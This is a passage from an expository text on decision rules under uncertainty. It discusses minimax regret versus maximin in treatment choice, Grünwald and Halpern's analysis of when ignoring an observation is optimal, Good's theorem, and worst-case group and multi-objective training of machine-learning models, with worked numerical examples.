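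*Minimax Regret Treatment Choice with Finite Samples and Missing Outcome Data* (Stoye, 2007) gives the exact minimax regret rule for choosing between two treatments with unknown success rates. If the trial has equal numbers of patients in each arm, the planner picks the treatment with the higher observed success rate and tosses a coin if they tie. If chance has assigned unequal numbers, the planner gives each treatment one point for each of its own successes and each of the other treatment's failures, then picks the one with more points. Suppose treatment A succeeds with six of nine patients and treatment B succeeds with its only patient. A gets six points and B gets four (its own success and A's three failures), so the planner picks A even though B has the higher success rate.

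Without data, the best plan is to toss a coin, which has a largest regret of 0.5. Guggenberger and Huang report that a trial with 300 patients per arm reduces this to 0.00694. Researchers know the exact best rule for only a few trial designs, so Guggenberger and Huang approximate it by "fictitious play", in which the planner and an imaginary opponent take turns choosing the best reply to the average of the other's past moves. The planner's reply is an ordinary Bayesian calculation, which avoids checking every decision rule separately. With 300 patients per arm there are more than $10^{13{,}000}$ rules, even after using the symmetry between the treatments, but the method came within rounding error of the known answer in 51 minutes.

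Minimax regret also weighs the two treatments more evenly than much of medical practice does. Researchers often recommend a new treatment only if a statistical test rejects the hypothesis that it is no better than standard care. That test limits how often they wrongly adopt the new treatment, usually to 5%, but doesn't account for how much harm each kind of mistake does. In *Econometrics for Decision Making*, Manski reports that picking the treatment with the higher success rate always came much closer to the smallest possible regret than using such a test did, across a wide range of sample sizes and designs.

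### When the data cannot settle which option is better

In the cases so far, a large enough trial would reveal the better treatment. Manski (2022, *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*) distinguishes uncertainty from a small sample, which shrinks as the sample grows, from uncertainty that more data of the same kind cannot remove. Economists call an effect "partially identified" when even unlimited data of that kind would only narrow it to a range. If the range includes both positive and negative values, no amount of such data will settle whether to adopt the new treatment.

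In *Econometrics for Decision Making*, Manski gives an example from juvenile sentencing in Utah. Judges confined 11% of offenders, and 23% of these committed no new offence within two years. Of the other 89%, 41% committed no new offence. Judges may have confined the offenders most likely to reoffend, so the records don't show what would have happened under a different sentence. Suppose the planner assumes nothing about those missing outcomes and must choose a single policy for everyone.

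| Policy | Possible share with no new offence | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|
| Confine every offender | 2.5% to 91.5% | 0.45 |
| Confine no offender | 36.5% to 47.5% | 0.55 |

The minimax-regret choice is to confine everyone, even though the confined offenders did worse in the records. Most offenders were never confined, so the records leave open the possibility that confinement works extremely well, and confining no one could therefore carry a large regret. The maximin choice over the states consistent with the records is to confine no one, because the worst-case success rate is 36.5% without confinement and 2.5% with it. This choice agrees with the raw success rates. The maximin planner uses the data here because she looks at the records before taking the worst case. If she chose a complete decision rule before seeing the records, she would also have to consider the state where everyone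 reoffends under either policy, and every rule would again be maximin.

If the planner can treat offenders differently, minimax regret confines a randomly chosen 55% of them and lowers the maximum regret to 0.25. Randomising helps because some offenders then get the better treatment, whichever one that is. If the planner has to pick one policy using only a sample, sampling error can have a similar effect by making the choice partly random. Manski computed the maximum regret for a planner who estimates which of two treatments has the smaller maximum regret and chooses that one. It was about 0.34 with 25 observations and 0.40 with 100, and it approaches 0.5 as the sample grows. It rises because a more accurate estimate makes the choice less random.

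### Borrowing evidence from other countries

The same thing happens when a government has no trial of its own and must rely on estimates from abroad. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* assumes that a policy's effect changes by at most $C$ for each unit of difference in countries' background characteristics. In its numerical example, $C$ is 2.5 and the most similar country is 7.5 units away, so the effect at home lies within 18.75 of the true effect there. The estimate from that country has a standard error of 3.9. A second country is 7.9 units away, and its estimate has a standard error of 2.4.

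Maximin never adopts the policy, whatever the estimates are. If the nearest country's estimate were 100, the effect at home would be above 60 even if the estimate were five standard errors too high, but maximin would still keep the status quo.

What minimax regret recommends depends on whether the possible difference between the two countries, 18.75, exceeds $\sqrt{\pi/2}$ (about 1.25) times the standard error. If it is smaller than that, only one rule is optimal, and it adopts the policy when a weighted sum of the estimates is positive. In the example the threshold is 4.9, well below 18.75, and the paper proves that infinitely many rules are then optimal. No rule that simply adopts when the nearest estimate passes some cutoff is among them. One optimal rule, for a nearest-country estimate of $Y$, adopts with probability

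$$\delta(Y) = \frac{Y + \rho}{2\rho} \quad \text{for } -\rho \le Y \le \rho,$$

never adopts below that range and always adopts above it. Here $\rho$ is just under 18.75. Another optimal rule adopts with probability $\Phi(Y/14.4)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

| Nearest country's estimate | First rule adopts | Second rule adopts | Maximin adopts |
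|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 23% | 24% | 0% |
| 10 | 77% | 76% | 0% |
| 20 | 100% | 92% | 0% |
| 40 | 100% | 99.7% | 0% |

These percentages can be the chance of adopting the policy nationally or the share of the population that receives it. Any mixture of the two rules is also optimal, so minimax regret does not determine how much to hedge when the estimate is 20. The paper suggests choosing the first rule because it randomises over the narrowest range of estimates. That rule randomises only when the estimated range for the effect at home includes zero.

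Both rules ignore the second country, although it is almost as similar and its estimate is more precise. An expected-utility planner would normally combine the two estimates and would never need to randomise.

A simple cutoff is not optimal here. If the true effects abroad are all zero, the effect at home could be 18.75 or −18.75, and the data would look the same either way. No rule can therefore have a largest regret below half of 18.75, or about 9.4, which both rules in the table achieve. Suppose instead that the government adopts the treatment whenever the estimate from the nearest country is positive. If the true effect in that country is 5, the government adopts about 90% of the time, but the effect at home could be −13.75, which gives an expected regret of about 12.4.

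If the standard error were above about 15, a yes-or-no rule would be optimal again, so a noisier estimate can lead to a firmer recommendation. This happens because the noise already makes the decision vary from one possible sample to another, and deliberate randomisation adds nothing. As the estimate becomes more precise, this variation shrinks and the government has to randomise deliberately.

The same formula applies to an observational study whose estimate may be off by up to $k$ because of unmeasured differences between treated and untreated people. With a standard error of 1 and $k = 2$, the first rule leads to certain adoption once the estimate exceeds about 1.88, which can happen even when the estimated range for the true effect includes slightly negative values.

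The paper proves that when normally distributed data leave the sign of the effect open, no other rule does at least as well as maximin in every state and better in some. Suppose a rival rule adopts more often than maximin for some distribution of the data. That distribution is consistent with both a helpful and a harmful policy, so the rival does worse if the policy is harmful. To do at least as well everywhere, it would have to adopt equally often under every such distribution, and with normal data that makes it the same rule. The same result holds for every decision rule, even one that adopts only when the estimates are bad. Arguing against the no-data rule therefore requires specifying which states matter more, or by how much.

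### When minimax regret ignores the data too

Stoye studied trials whose participants represent only part of the target population, for instance because they all volunteered. Let $p$ be the share of the population they represent. The rest of the population might respond in any way at all.

When $p$ is below 1, there is a sample size beyond which more participants do not reduce the largest regret. It cannot fall below $(1-p)/2$, because the two treatments might be equally good for people like the participants and completely different for everyone else. If $p$ is 80%, a trial with 25 participants reduces the largest regret to this limit of 0.1, and a trial with a million would do no better. If $p$ is 50% or less, participants after the first do not reduce the largest regret.

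A planner who minimizes maximum regret without knowing $p$ acts as if it had the lowest value she considers possible. If that value is zero, one optimal plan is to toss a coin whatever the trial shows. This limits her largest regret to 0.5, whereas following the trial could make her almost certain to choose wrongly if the rest of the population responds in the opposite way to the participants. The coin toss is a no-data rule like those that maximin produces, so Stoye concludes that such rules may not be the best argument for preferring minimax regret to maximin. An expected-utility planner who gave some probability to larger values of $p$ would generally let a strong enough trial result affect her choice, unless she also expected other people to respond in the opposite way.

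Precise information about patients can cause the same problem if the planner assumes nothing about how the response to treatment varies with, for example, weight. When there are only a few weight categories, Stoye's rule decides for each category using only that category's trial results. When the planner records exact weights, practically no future patient will match anyone in the trial. In *Econometrics for Decision Making*, Manski describes a later result by Stoye that minimax regret can then ignore the trial entirely. Assuming that patients of similar weight respond similarly would let the planner learn from the trial. The expected-utility rule also ignores the trial if its prior is the worst-case prior from Stoye's proof, under which one patient's response does not help predict another's.

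### The dispute over ultrapessimism

Savage believed that switching from payoffs to regret removed the problem. Parmigiani (1992), in *Minimax, Information and Ultrapessimism*, gave a counterexample in which minimax regret is ultrapessimistic but ordinary minimax isn't. Parmigiani also studied problems in which the planner can keep experimenting before choosing between two actions, and proved that whenever there are at least three states, the minimax rule is ultrapessimistic for some experiment, whether or not the payoffs are in regret form.

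An experiment can be useful but worth nothing under minimax regret. Suppose a new treatment is either better than the status quo by 1, worse by 1 or worse by 0.5. A test reveals whether it is worse by 0.5 but cannot tell the other two states apart. Without the test, the planner can do no better than toss a coin, which gives a maximum regret of 0.5. The test doesn't lower this, because she would still toss a coin if the result left the other two states possible, so she would pay nothing for it. An expected-utility planner who gives the three states probabilities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 would pay for the test, because it halves her expected regret from 0.4 to 0.2.

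Sadler (2015), in *Minimax and the value of information*, defends minimax regret. In some problems no experiment has any value to a maximin planner, but it is always possible to devise one that has value to a minimax-regret planner. One such problem is the choice between a status quo that cures 50% of patients and a new treatment that cures either 40% or 80%. Even a perfect trial is worth nothing under maximin, because the worst-case cure rate is 50% with or without it. Under minimax regret, the best plan without a trial is to adopt the new treatment with probability 3/4, which gives a maximum regret of 0.075. A perfect trial would reduce this to zero, so the planner would give up as many as 7.5 cures per hundred patients to run it.

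Sadler adds that expected-utility planners also refuse to pay for some relevant experiments, such as a test too weak to change their decision. That makes Parmigiani's result less damaging to minimax regret, since refusing one experiment is much less extreme than refusing all of them. But it doesn't help a planner whose only available experiment is one that minimax regret ignores, as in Stoye's trial with an unknown share of volunteers. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* sides with Sadler on practical grounds. It judges ultrapessimism to be a greater concern for maximin than for minimax regret, because researchers have found many realistic treatment problems where minimax regret gives sensible rules that use the data.

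## An observation whose bearing on the outcome is unknown

In a clinical trial, the planner knows how likely each result is in each possible state. People often know less about what they observe. In *When Ignorance is Bliss*, Grünwald and Halpern (2004) consider a doctor who must decide whether a patient has flu or tuberculosis. She knows how common each disease is among her patients, and then she learns the patient's address. Tuberculosis may be more common in some parts of the city than in others, but she doesn't know which parts or by how much.

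Many doctors would ignore the address. A doctor following the maximin rule also ignores it if she chooses a complete plan before hearing it. If she hears the address first and only then considers the worst case, the same rule can lead her to toss a coin, which is often much worse.

### Why the best plan ignores the address

Let $X$ be the address and $Y$ the disease. The doctor knows $\Pr_Y$, the overall frequency of each disease, and she allows every joint distribution of $X$ and $Y$ with those frequencies. Call this set $\mathcal{P}$. Each distribution in it describes one possible relation between address and disease, and plays the part of an objective. Her loss $L(y, a)$ depends on the disease $y$ and the treatment $a$, but not on the address. Let $a^*$ be the treatment with the lowest expected loss when she knows only the overall frequencies. Proposition 2.1 of *When Ignorance is Bliss*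 is that

$$E_{\Pr_Y}[L(Y, a^*)] \;=\; \inf_{\delta}\ \sup_{\Pr \in \mathcal{P}} E_{\Pr}[L(Y, \delta(X))].$$

In words, giving everyone $a^*$ achieves the smallest worst-case loss that any plan can achieve.

The proof has two steps. First, $a^*$ has the same expected loss under every relation, because that loss depends only on the overall frequencies. Second, no plan can guarantee less. The set $\mathcal{P}$ includes distributions in which address and disease are independent, and under any of these a plan $\delta$ has an expected loss of

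$$\sum_x \Pr(x) \sum_y \Pr\nolimits_Y(y)\, L(y, \delta(x)) \;\ge\; \sum_x \Pr(x)\, E_{\Pr_Y}[L(Y, a^*)] \;=\; E_{\Pr_Y}[L(Y, a^*)].$$

The inequality holds because the inner sum is the loss of some treatment against the overall frequencies, and $a^*$ is the treatment with the smallest such loss. If $a^*$ is the only best treatment, a plan that departs from it at any address does strictly worse under some independent distribution, so the no-data rule is the only maximin plan.

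Suppose one third of the patients have tuberculosis and the rest have flu, the city has two districts, and any wrong diagnosis has a loss of 1. Always diagnosing flu then has an expected loss of 1/3.

| Relation between address and disease | Always diagnose flu | Diagnose tuberculosis in the north, flu in the south |
|---|---|---|
| All tuberculosis in the north, all flu in the south | 1/3 | 0 |
| No relation, half the patients in each district | 1/3 | 1/2 |
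| All tuberculosis in the south, all flu in the north | 1/3 | 1 |

An expected-utility doctor may well ignore the address too. Suppose she gives even odds to the first and last rows of the table. A northern address makes the last row twice as likely as the first, because two thirds of patients would live in the north if the last row were true, and one third if the first were. The probability of tuberculosis stays at 1/3. In the choice between a new treatment and a safe status quo, the least-favourable prior assigned probability 1 to the new treatment being worse. Here the least-favourable prior can be a balanced opinion that a sensible doctor might hold, so ignoring the data is much easier to defend.

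A doctor who minimizes the largest regret also ignores the address. Swapping the districts' names doesn't change the set of possible relations, so treating the districts differently cannot lower the doctor's largest regret. Among the plans that treat the districts alike, always diagnosing flu has the lowest loss under every relation.

### Hearing the address first

Now suppose the doctor makes no plan. She hears that the patient lives in the north, updates every distribution in $\mathcal{P}$ and then takes the worst case. For any number $q$ between 0 and 1, some distribution in $\mathcal{P}$ has a tuberculosis rate of $q$ in the north. If few patients live there, for example, all of them or none of them could have the disease without changing the overall rate. The probability of tuberculosis, which was exactly 1/3 before she heard where the patient lives, can therefore now be anything between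 0 and 1.

Given that range, tossing a coin gives the best guarantee. Its expected loss is 1/2 whatever the true relation between address and disease, compared with 1/3 for ignoring the address. The gap grows as tuberculosis becomes rarer. If only 1% of patients had it, always diagnosing flu would have an expected loss of 0.01, while a doctor who updated on the address first would still toss a coin and have an expected loss of 0.5.

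A southern address has the same effect. Statisticians call it dilation when the range of probabilities widens whatever the observation is. Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, cite an example from the statistician Peter Walley, with two tosses of a fair coin where the second may depend on the first in any way. Before the first toss, the second has a 1/2 chance of landing heads. Afterwards the chance could be anything, since the second toss might be certain to match the first or certain to differ from it. The wider range seems a fair description of what an observer knows, but it causes problems when she uses it for a worst-case decision.

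One result is inconsistency over time. Before hearing the address, the doctor's best plan is to always diagnose flu. After hearing it, she prefers to toss a coin, and she could have predicted this change of mind, since either address would cause it. Her expected loss also rises from 1/3 to 1/2 when she learns the address, so she would give up as much as 1/6 of the loss from a wrong diagnosis to avoid learning it.

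The wide range is also a poor forecast. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 10% of the days for which she gives a 10% chance of rain. A doctor who updates every distribution gives all her patients the same range, from 0 to 100%, although she knows that exactly one third of them have tuberculosis. If she ignores the address, she gives each patient a probability of 1/3, which matches the overall frequency. But calibration alone would not justify ignoring the address. A doctor who knew that all tuberculosis patients lived in the north would still be calibrated if she gave everyone a probability of 1/3, but she would be ignoring useful information.

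### Good's theorem

Paying to avoid information conflicts with a well-known result about expected utility, which the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds forerunners in an unpublished note by the philosopher Frank Ramsey and in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson. An agent with a single prior can either act now or make a free observation $x$ and then act. Acting now is worth the left-hand side below, and waiting is worth the right-hand side:

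$$\max_a \sum_x P(x)\, E[u(a) \mid x] \;\le\; \sum_x P(x)\, \max_a E[u(a) \mid x].$$

On the left, the agent must choose the same action whatever she observes, while on the right she can choose a different action for each observation, so she can never expect to do worse. She expects to do strictly better if some observation with positive probability would make her current choice worse than another action. The proof assumes that making the observation does not itself reduce her utility or affect the outcome, and that she will update by Bayes' rule. Graves extends the result to evidence that the agent does not learn for certain in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*.

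Good's theorem is about the loss an agent expects under her own prior. Suppose the doctor believes that half her patients live in each district, and that two thirds of the northern patients and none of the southern ones have tuberculosis. By diagnosing tuberculosis in the north and flu in the south, she expects to lower her loss from 1/3 to 1/6. If address and disease are unrelated, her loss rises to 1/2 instead. The theorem gives her a good reason to use the address if she trusts her prior, but using it can increase her loss if the prior is wrong.

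A maximin doctor who plans in advance never pays to avoid a free observation either. The observation only adds to the plans available, and she can still choose one that ignores it, so her worst-case loss cannot rise. If it does not fall, the observation is worth nothing to her, but only the doctor who takes the worst case after the observation gives it a negative value. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) accordingly studies values of information specific to each decision rule.

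### Seidenfeld's objection and two kinds of opponent

Teddy Seidenfeld, a philosopher and statistician, noticed the same willingness to pay for ignorance and took it as evidence against choosing after the observation, which Grünwald and Halpern call the "local" strategy. They call choosing a whole plan in advance the "global" strategy. Seidenfeld also objected to maximin more generally, because the two strategies lead to different decisions. A rule seems defective if its result depends on when the agent applies it. With a single prior, the agent reaches the same decision whether it plans ahead or waits, as the first section explained.

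In *When Ignorance is Bliss*, Grünwald and Halpern regard both ignoring the information and planning in advance as reasonable, and prefer both to the local strategy. They don't think planning for the worst case is the only reasonable approach, and suggest that minimax regret may sometimes suit a problem better than maximin.

Their later paper gives a fuller answer, in which the agent plays against a bookie who chooses the distribution from $\mathcal{P}$. In one game, the bookie chooses before anyone sees $X$, and the agent's best strategy is to plan in advance. In the other, the bookie chooses after seeing $X$, and the agent's best strategy is to update every distribution and then optimize for the worst case. Both players learn $X$ in the second game, but the information may help the bookie more than the agent. Grünwald and Halpern conclude that there is no real inconsistency. The agent should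 decide which game she is playing and use the strategy for that game both before and after the observation.

One of their examples, given here with round numbers, shows why the order matters. Suppose the doctor has two theories of the city. In the first, 90% of patients live in the north, where 90% have tuberculosis, and the other 10% live in the south, where 10% have it. The second theory swaps north and south. Under either theory, 82% of all patients have tuberculosis, so always diagnosing it has an expected loss of 0.18.

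A northern address is nine times as likely under the first theory as under the second, so if the bookie chose before the patient arrived, the address is evidence for the first theory. A doctor who updates each theory separately loses this evidence. She keeps both theories, one with a 90% chance of tuberculosis and the other with 10%, and takes the worst case, ignoring how likely each made the address. She then tosses a coin and loses 0.5. Taylor's AI lost evidence in the same way when its builders treated the signal as already known.

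The reply seems right for the doctor. The relation between address and disease is unknown, but nobody changes it when a patient walks in, so planning in advance fits her situation better. But she then has to stick to the plan after hearing the address and remember which distributions were possible beforehand. If she applies maximin afresh to her updated probabilities, she is back to tossing a coin.

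Another response is to give up maximin. Troffaes notes that Seidenfeld compared maximin with E-admissibility and argued against maximin when decisions come in sequence. E-admissibility permits any option that is best under at least one allowed probability distribution. If the probability of tuberculosis could be anything from 0 to 100%, E-admissibility permits either diagnosis. The doctor can therefore keep to her plan of diagnosing flu, but the rule gives her no reason to prefer that plan.

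### A conventional prior and a few records

The doctor could adopt a prior over the possible relations, and Good's theorem would then apply. But she might have no real opinion and choose a standard "noninformative" prior for convenience. Grünwald and Halpern compare this approach with ignoring the observation, for an agent who has a small sample of earlier cases.

Their prior treats every possible share of tuberculosis patients living in the north as equally likely, and separately does the same for flu patients. A doctor who uses this prior ignores a patient's address until she has one earlier record. If the overall tuberculosis rate is 1/3 and her one recorded patient had tuberculosis and lived in the north, her probability that the next northern patient has tuberculosis rises from 1/3 to 0.4.

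Suppose that half of all patients have each disease, half live in each district, and address and disease are unrelated. A wrong diagnosis of tuberculosis has a loss of 1.4, and a wrong diagnosis of flu has a loss of 1, so always diagnosing flu has an expected loss of 0.5. After four records, chance patterns sometimes lead the doctor with the uniform prior to diagnose tuberculosis, which raises her expected loss by 0.2. Grünwald and Halpern put the probability of this at about 35%, which would make her overall expected loss 14% higher than if she had ignored the address. Their figures look slightly too high. Of the 256 equally likely sets of four records, 72 lead her to diagnose tuberculosis, so the probability is 28% and her expected loss is about 11% higher.

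The effect occurs in either case. It arises because the usual noninformative priors give zero probability to exact independence, so the doctor treats chance patterns as weak evidence of a relation. Grünwald and Halpern suggest a prior that gives independence a probability of one half, which would do better here. With enough records, any reasonable prior leads to the right decision.

But this comparison assumes the relation between address and disease that most favours ignoring the address. If the two match perfectly, the doctor with the uniform prior diagnoses every patient correctly after four records, while a doctor who ignores the address still loses 0.5. Measured by regret, using the prior is far better across these two cases. The 11% also doesn't contradict Good's theorem, because the theorem averages over the relations in the doctor's prior and the 11% is her extra loss under only one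 relation.

### What partial knowledge changes

Proposition 2.1 assumes that the doctor knows nothing about how address and disease are related. The later paper extends the result to doctors who know something about this. Suppose that, for every overall frequency of the diseases she allows, her set of distributions contains one with that frequency in which address and disease are independent. Then some no-data rule is maximin, by essentially the same proof.

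A doctor who uses maximin can therefore learn a lot about the districts and still ignore the address. Suppose she knows that half her patients live in each district and that tuberculosis is at least as common in the north as in the south. With an overall rate of 1/3, the northern rate lies between 1/3 and 2/3. The two districts could still have equal rates, so under maximin she always diagnoses flu. Under minimax regret, she now uses the address and diagnoses tuberculosis in a randomly chosen half of the northern patients, which lowers the largest regret from 1/6 to 1/12. If she maximizes expected utility, she diagnoses tuberculosis in the north when she expects the northern rate to be above 1/2.

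Ruling out independence isn't always enough to change the maximin plan. If the doctor learned that the northern rate was at least 40%, she would still diagnose flu everywhere, because flu could be the more common disease in the north. The plan changes only when the lowest possible northern rate passes 50%.

Partial knowledge can also make dilation harmless. If 1% of all patients have tuberculosis and half of all patients live in each district, the northern rate can be at most 2%. Learning that a patient lives in the north still widens the range of probabilities from exactly 1% to between 0 and 2%, but a doctor who then decides by the worst case will diagnose flu, as she would have planned.

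Updating first always gives a maximin plan when the set of distributions is rectangular, a condition that the economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider stated in its general form in 2003. A set is rectangular if any allowed distribution of addresses can be combined with any allowed disease rates, chosen separately for each address. Suppose the doctor knows only that the tuberculosis rate is between 10% and 30% in the north and between 60% and 80% in the south. Whether she plans ahead or waits to learn the address, she diagnoses flu in the north and tuberculosis in the south. Her original set was not rectangular because the overall rate was known, so a higher rate in one district meant a lower rate in the other. She lost that link when she considered the worst case for each address separately.

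The address can matter even if it provides no information about the disease, as long as it affects the loss from a wrong diagnosis. Suppose the flu clinic is in the north and the tuberculosis clinic is in the south, and a wrong diagnosis causes a loss of 2 if the right clinic is across town and 1 if it is nearby. Half of all patients have each disease, and the relation between disease and address is again unknown. Any plan that ignores the address has a worst-case expected loss of 1. The doctor does better by diagnosing, with probability 2/3, the disease whose clinic is across town. If the patient has that disease, the doctor is wrong with probability 1/3 and the loss is 2. If the patient has the other disease, the doctor is wrong with probability 2/3 and the loss is 1, so the expected loss is 2/3 in both cases.

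In a version of the Monty Hall problem with a small charge for switching doors, neither ignoring the observation nor updating every distribution gives the best plan. A contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a car, and the host then opens another door that hides a goat. The contestant doesn't know how the host chooses when both of the other doors hide goats. But the host never reveals the car, so the door he opens and the location of the car cannot be independent. The maximin plan is to always switch, which wins two times in three however the host chooses. A contestant who ignores the host keeps the first door and wins one time in three. A contestant who updates every distribution finds that the chance her first door hides the car could be anything from 0 to 1/2. She then plans for the worst case, so she switches about half the time and wins about half the time.

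## Training models for the worst mixture of losses or rewards

The doctor in the previous section was unsure about one fact, how address relates to disease. People who train a model to serve several groups or pursue several goals have a different problem, because all their objectives apply at once. Data can show how well the model does on each objective, but the maximin rule responds only to those on which the model does worst, so a prediction based on a thousand examples can depend on just twenty of them.

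### A game between a model and its weights

Builders of translation software can score a model in several ways. BLEU counts short runs of words that match a human translation, and a model trained on BLEU alone overfits to short sentences. METEOR also gives credit for synonyms. Cortes, Gonzalvo and colleagues (2020), in *Agnostic Learning with Multiple Objectives*, point out that builders usually give such scores equal weights by default, and that this can make a model much worse on one score even if the average improves. They propose to train for the worst weighting instead:

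$$\min_{h}\ \max_{\lambda \in \Lambda}\ \sum_k \lambda_k L_k(h).$$

Here $L_k(h)$ is the expected loss of model $h$ on measure $k$, and $\Lambda$ is the set of weightings that the builders consider possible. This is the maximin rule with losses in place of payoffs. "Agnostic" means that the builders do not commit to any one weighting.

The training algorithm treats the formula as a game between the model and the weights. At each step, the model's parameters move in the direction that lowers the weighted loss, and the weights move in the direction that raises it. If either leaves its allowed set, the algorithm moves it back to the nearest allowed point. At the end it averages the parameters over all steps, which works when the losses are convex. *Panprediction* (2025) describes two common variants. If the model and the weights both change gradually, the result is a random mixture of models.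 If all the weight instead goes to the worst objective at each step, the result can be a single model.

*Locally Adaptive Multi-Objective Learning* (2026) gives a version for predictions made one at a time. Given the current weights and a new case, the model makes the prediction that is best against the worst possible outcome. Once the true outcome is known, the multiplicative weights method from the first section updates the weights, so each outcome affects later predictions.

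Cortes and colleagues measure every loss on the same examples, so if one loss has zero weight, the examples still influence the model through the others. The builders need enough data to estimate all the losses well, but they don't need more data for each weighting they allow. If every estimated loss is within 0.01 of its true value, so is every weighted average of them. By this argument, the amount of data needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of losses. *Generalization In Multi-Objective Machine Learning* (2022) also gives a bound that does not depend on how many weightings the builders allow, and notes that the bound from Cortes and colleagues would require data to grow in proportion to the number of losses.

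### Three groups and one estimate

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, uses the same formula, but $L_k$ is the average loss on the examples from group $k$. (A group can also be a training environment, as in the next section.) Each example now counts towards only one loss, so if a group has zero weight, its examples do too.

Suppose a model must predict the same number for everyone. The training data contain 10 examples from a group with a mean of 0, 980 from a group with a mean of 1, and 10 from a group with a mean of 10. The loss is squared error, and all three groups are equally noisy.

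| Method | Prediction if the middle mean is 1 | Prediction if the middle mean is 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Pool all the examples | 1.08 | 8.92 |
| Give each group equal weight | 3.67 | 6.33 |
| Minimise the worst group's loss | 5 | 5 |

Predicting 5 gives a loss of 25 on the first and third groups, plus the noise, and 16 on the middle group. Any other prediction is further from 0 or from 10, so its worst loss is higher. The least-favourable weighting is (1/2, 0, 1/2), so the middle group has no influence as long as its mean lies between 0 and 10. Moving that mean from 1 to 9 leaves the best prediction at 5, even though the group supplies 98% of the data.

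This rule does use data, since raising the third group's mean from 10 to 12 would raise the prediction to 6. But the prediction depends on very few examples. If individual outcomes have a standard deviation of 2, the standard error is about 0.06 for the pooled estimate and about 0.46 for the worst-group estimate.

The first two methods in the table maximise expected utility under a fixed weighting, and both respond to the middle group. How much worse maximin does on average depends on which average the builders care about. Compared with pooling, it lowers the worst group's loss from about 80 to 25 but raises the average loss over all the examples from 0.8 to 16.2, excluding noise. That could be sensible if each group were a hospital that had to meet a minimum standard, but it would be hard to defend if the third group were a handful of faulty records.

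Cortes and colleagues prove that when the worst-case solution is unique, no other model does at least as well on every loss and better on one. The prediction of 5 has this property even though the middle group has zero weight, because a lower prediction would reduce the middle group's loss but increase the third group's.

When the solution is not unique, giving a group zero weight can waste its data. Suppose the model can recognise members of the middle group but cannot tell the other two groups apart. It predicts 5 for those two, and the worst loss is then 25 for any middle-group prediction from −4 to 6. Maximin treats all of these predictions as equally good, even though 1 is the best fit to the middle group's 980 examples. Any positive weight on the middle group would select 1 without increasing the loss for the other groups.

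### Noise, units and the dominant group

A group can have a high loss because its outcomes are hard to predict, even if the model is serving it as well as possible. In the three-group example, suppose the first group's noise has variance $\sigma_1^2$ and the third group's has variance $\sigma_3^2$. If the middle group is no noisier than the first, the two outer losses are equal at

$$\theta = 5 + \frac{\sigma_3^2 - \sigma_1^2}{20}.$$

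With variances of 4 and 64, the prediction moves from 5 to 8. Once the difference in variance reaches 100, the prediction is 10, the third group has all the weight, and the first group has a squared error of 100 for no good reason. The third group's loss remains the largest, but no prediction can reduce it further.

A single recording error can have the same effect. If someone enters 110 instead of 10 for one member of the third group, the group's mean rises to 20 and its variance rises by 900. The worst-group prediction rises from 5 to 20, while the pooled estimate rises only from 1.08 to 1.18.

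Builders can reduce this problem by using minimax regret across groups, which subtracts each group's best achievable loss before taking the worst case. The noise then cancels, and the prediction goes back to 5 however noisy the third group is. After the recording error, the prediction would be 10 instead of 20.

However, the builders have to estimate these baselines. They could train a separate model for each group, but with only ten examples a flexible model might memorise them all and reach zero loss, and subtracting a baseline of zero would change nothing. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) includes a method for language models that avoids this step. It sets a lower bound a fixed margin below each loss's starting value, trains on the logarithm of the distance above that bound, and adjusts the weights according to how much each loss has just improved.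 A constant amount of noise cancels here too, but the method measures progress from the start of training rather than distance to the best achievable loss.

Changing the units can change which prediction has the smallest worst-case loss, even when every loss uses the same data. Suppose a model must predict one number for five lengths, 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10 centimetres, and the builders want to minimise the larger of the average squared error and the average absolute error. The squared error is lowest at the mean, 2 centimetres, where it averages 16 and the absolute error averages only 3.2, so the best choice is 2. If the builders measure in decimetres instead, the last length becomes 1. Predicting 0 then gives an average of 0.2 on both losses, and any other prediction raises the absolute error, so the best choice is the median, 0.

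Subtracting the best achievable losses reduces the effect of the units but doesn't remove it. The prediction is then about 1.16 centimetres when the builders work in centimetres and about 0.42 centimetres when they work in decimetres.

In *Agnostic Learning with Multiple Objectives* (2020), Cortes and colleagues normalised the losses in their experiments and suggest penalising weight on losses that change steeply with the prediction. One NeurIPS reviewer doubted that all losses should always be put on the same scale. That seems right, since choosing the scale is itself a judgement, as in the first section. Another reviewer noted that the experiments used only classification losses, which all serve much the same goal. The experiments therefore didn't test the hardest conflicts, where one goal can be met only at the expense of another.

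### Models that fit every group

The three groups compete because the model must predict the same number for everyone. A model given each person's group as an input would predict 0, 1 and 10 for the three groups, and they would no longer conflict.

Large neural networks can fit every training example almost perfectly. The training loss is then close to zero on every group, and therefore under every weighting, so minimizing the worst case can improve almost nothing. Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO fails with such networks for this reason. The networks did poorly on new examples from some groups, even though their training loss on those groups was near zero.

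They stopped the network from fitting the training data so closely, either by penalizing large parameters more strongly or by ending training early. Group DRO then raised accuracy on the worst group by 10 to 40 percentage points in a language task and two image tasks, while average accuracy stayed high. When the fit is perfect, the network uses every example but the weights on the groups no longer matter, which is the opposite of the problem in the three-group example.

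### Searching for the hardest mixture

The minimax theorem also does not apply directly to neural networks, because it requires a loss that is convex in the variables being optimized, and a network's loss is not convex in its parameters. *MixMax* (Thudi and Maddison, 2024) avoids this problem by optimizing over prediction functions instead, since common losses are convex in the predictions. It allows every bounded prediction function, which is a reasonable approximation for a very flexible model.

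Under these conditions, Thudi and Maddison prove that the builders can solve the game in two stages. The builders first find the least-favourable weighting, which is the mixture of groups whose best achievable loss is highest. They then train a model on that mixture in the ordinary way. In general, a best choice under the least-favourable weighting may not be a maximin choice, as discussed in the first section. This problem doesn't arise for squared error or for cross-entropy (a loss that penalises giving the correct label a low probability), because each mixture then has essentially one best predictor.

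For squared error, the hardest mixture is the one whose outcomes vary most once the inputs are known. The three-group example has no inputs. Its variance, excluding noise, is 0.8 when the groups keep their natural proportions and 20.2 when they have equal weights. The variance reaches its maximum of 25 when each outer group has half the weight, and the mean of that mixture is 5, as before.

Their method, MixMax, searches for the mixture as follows.

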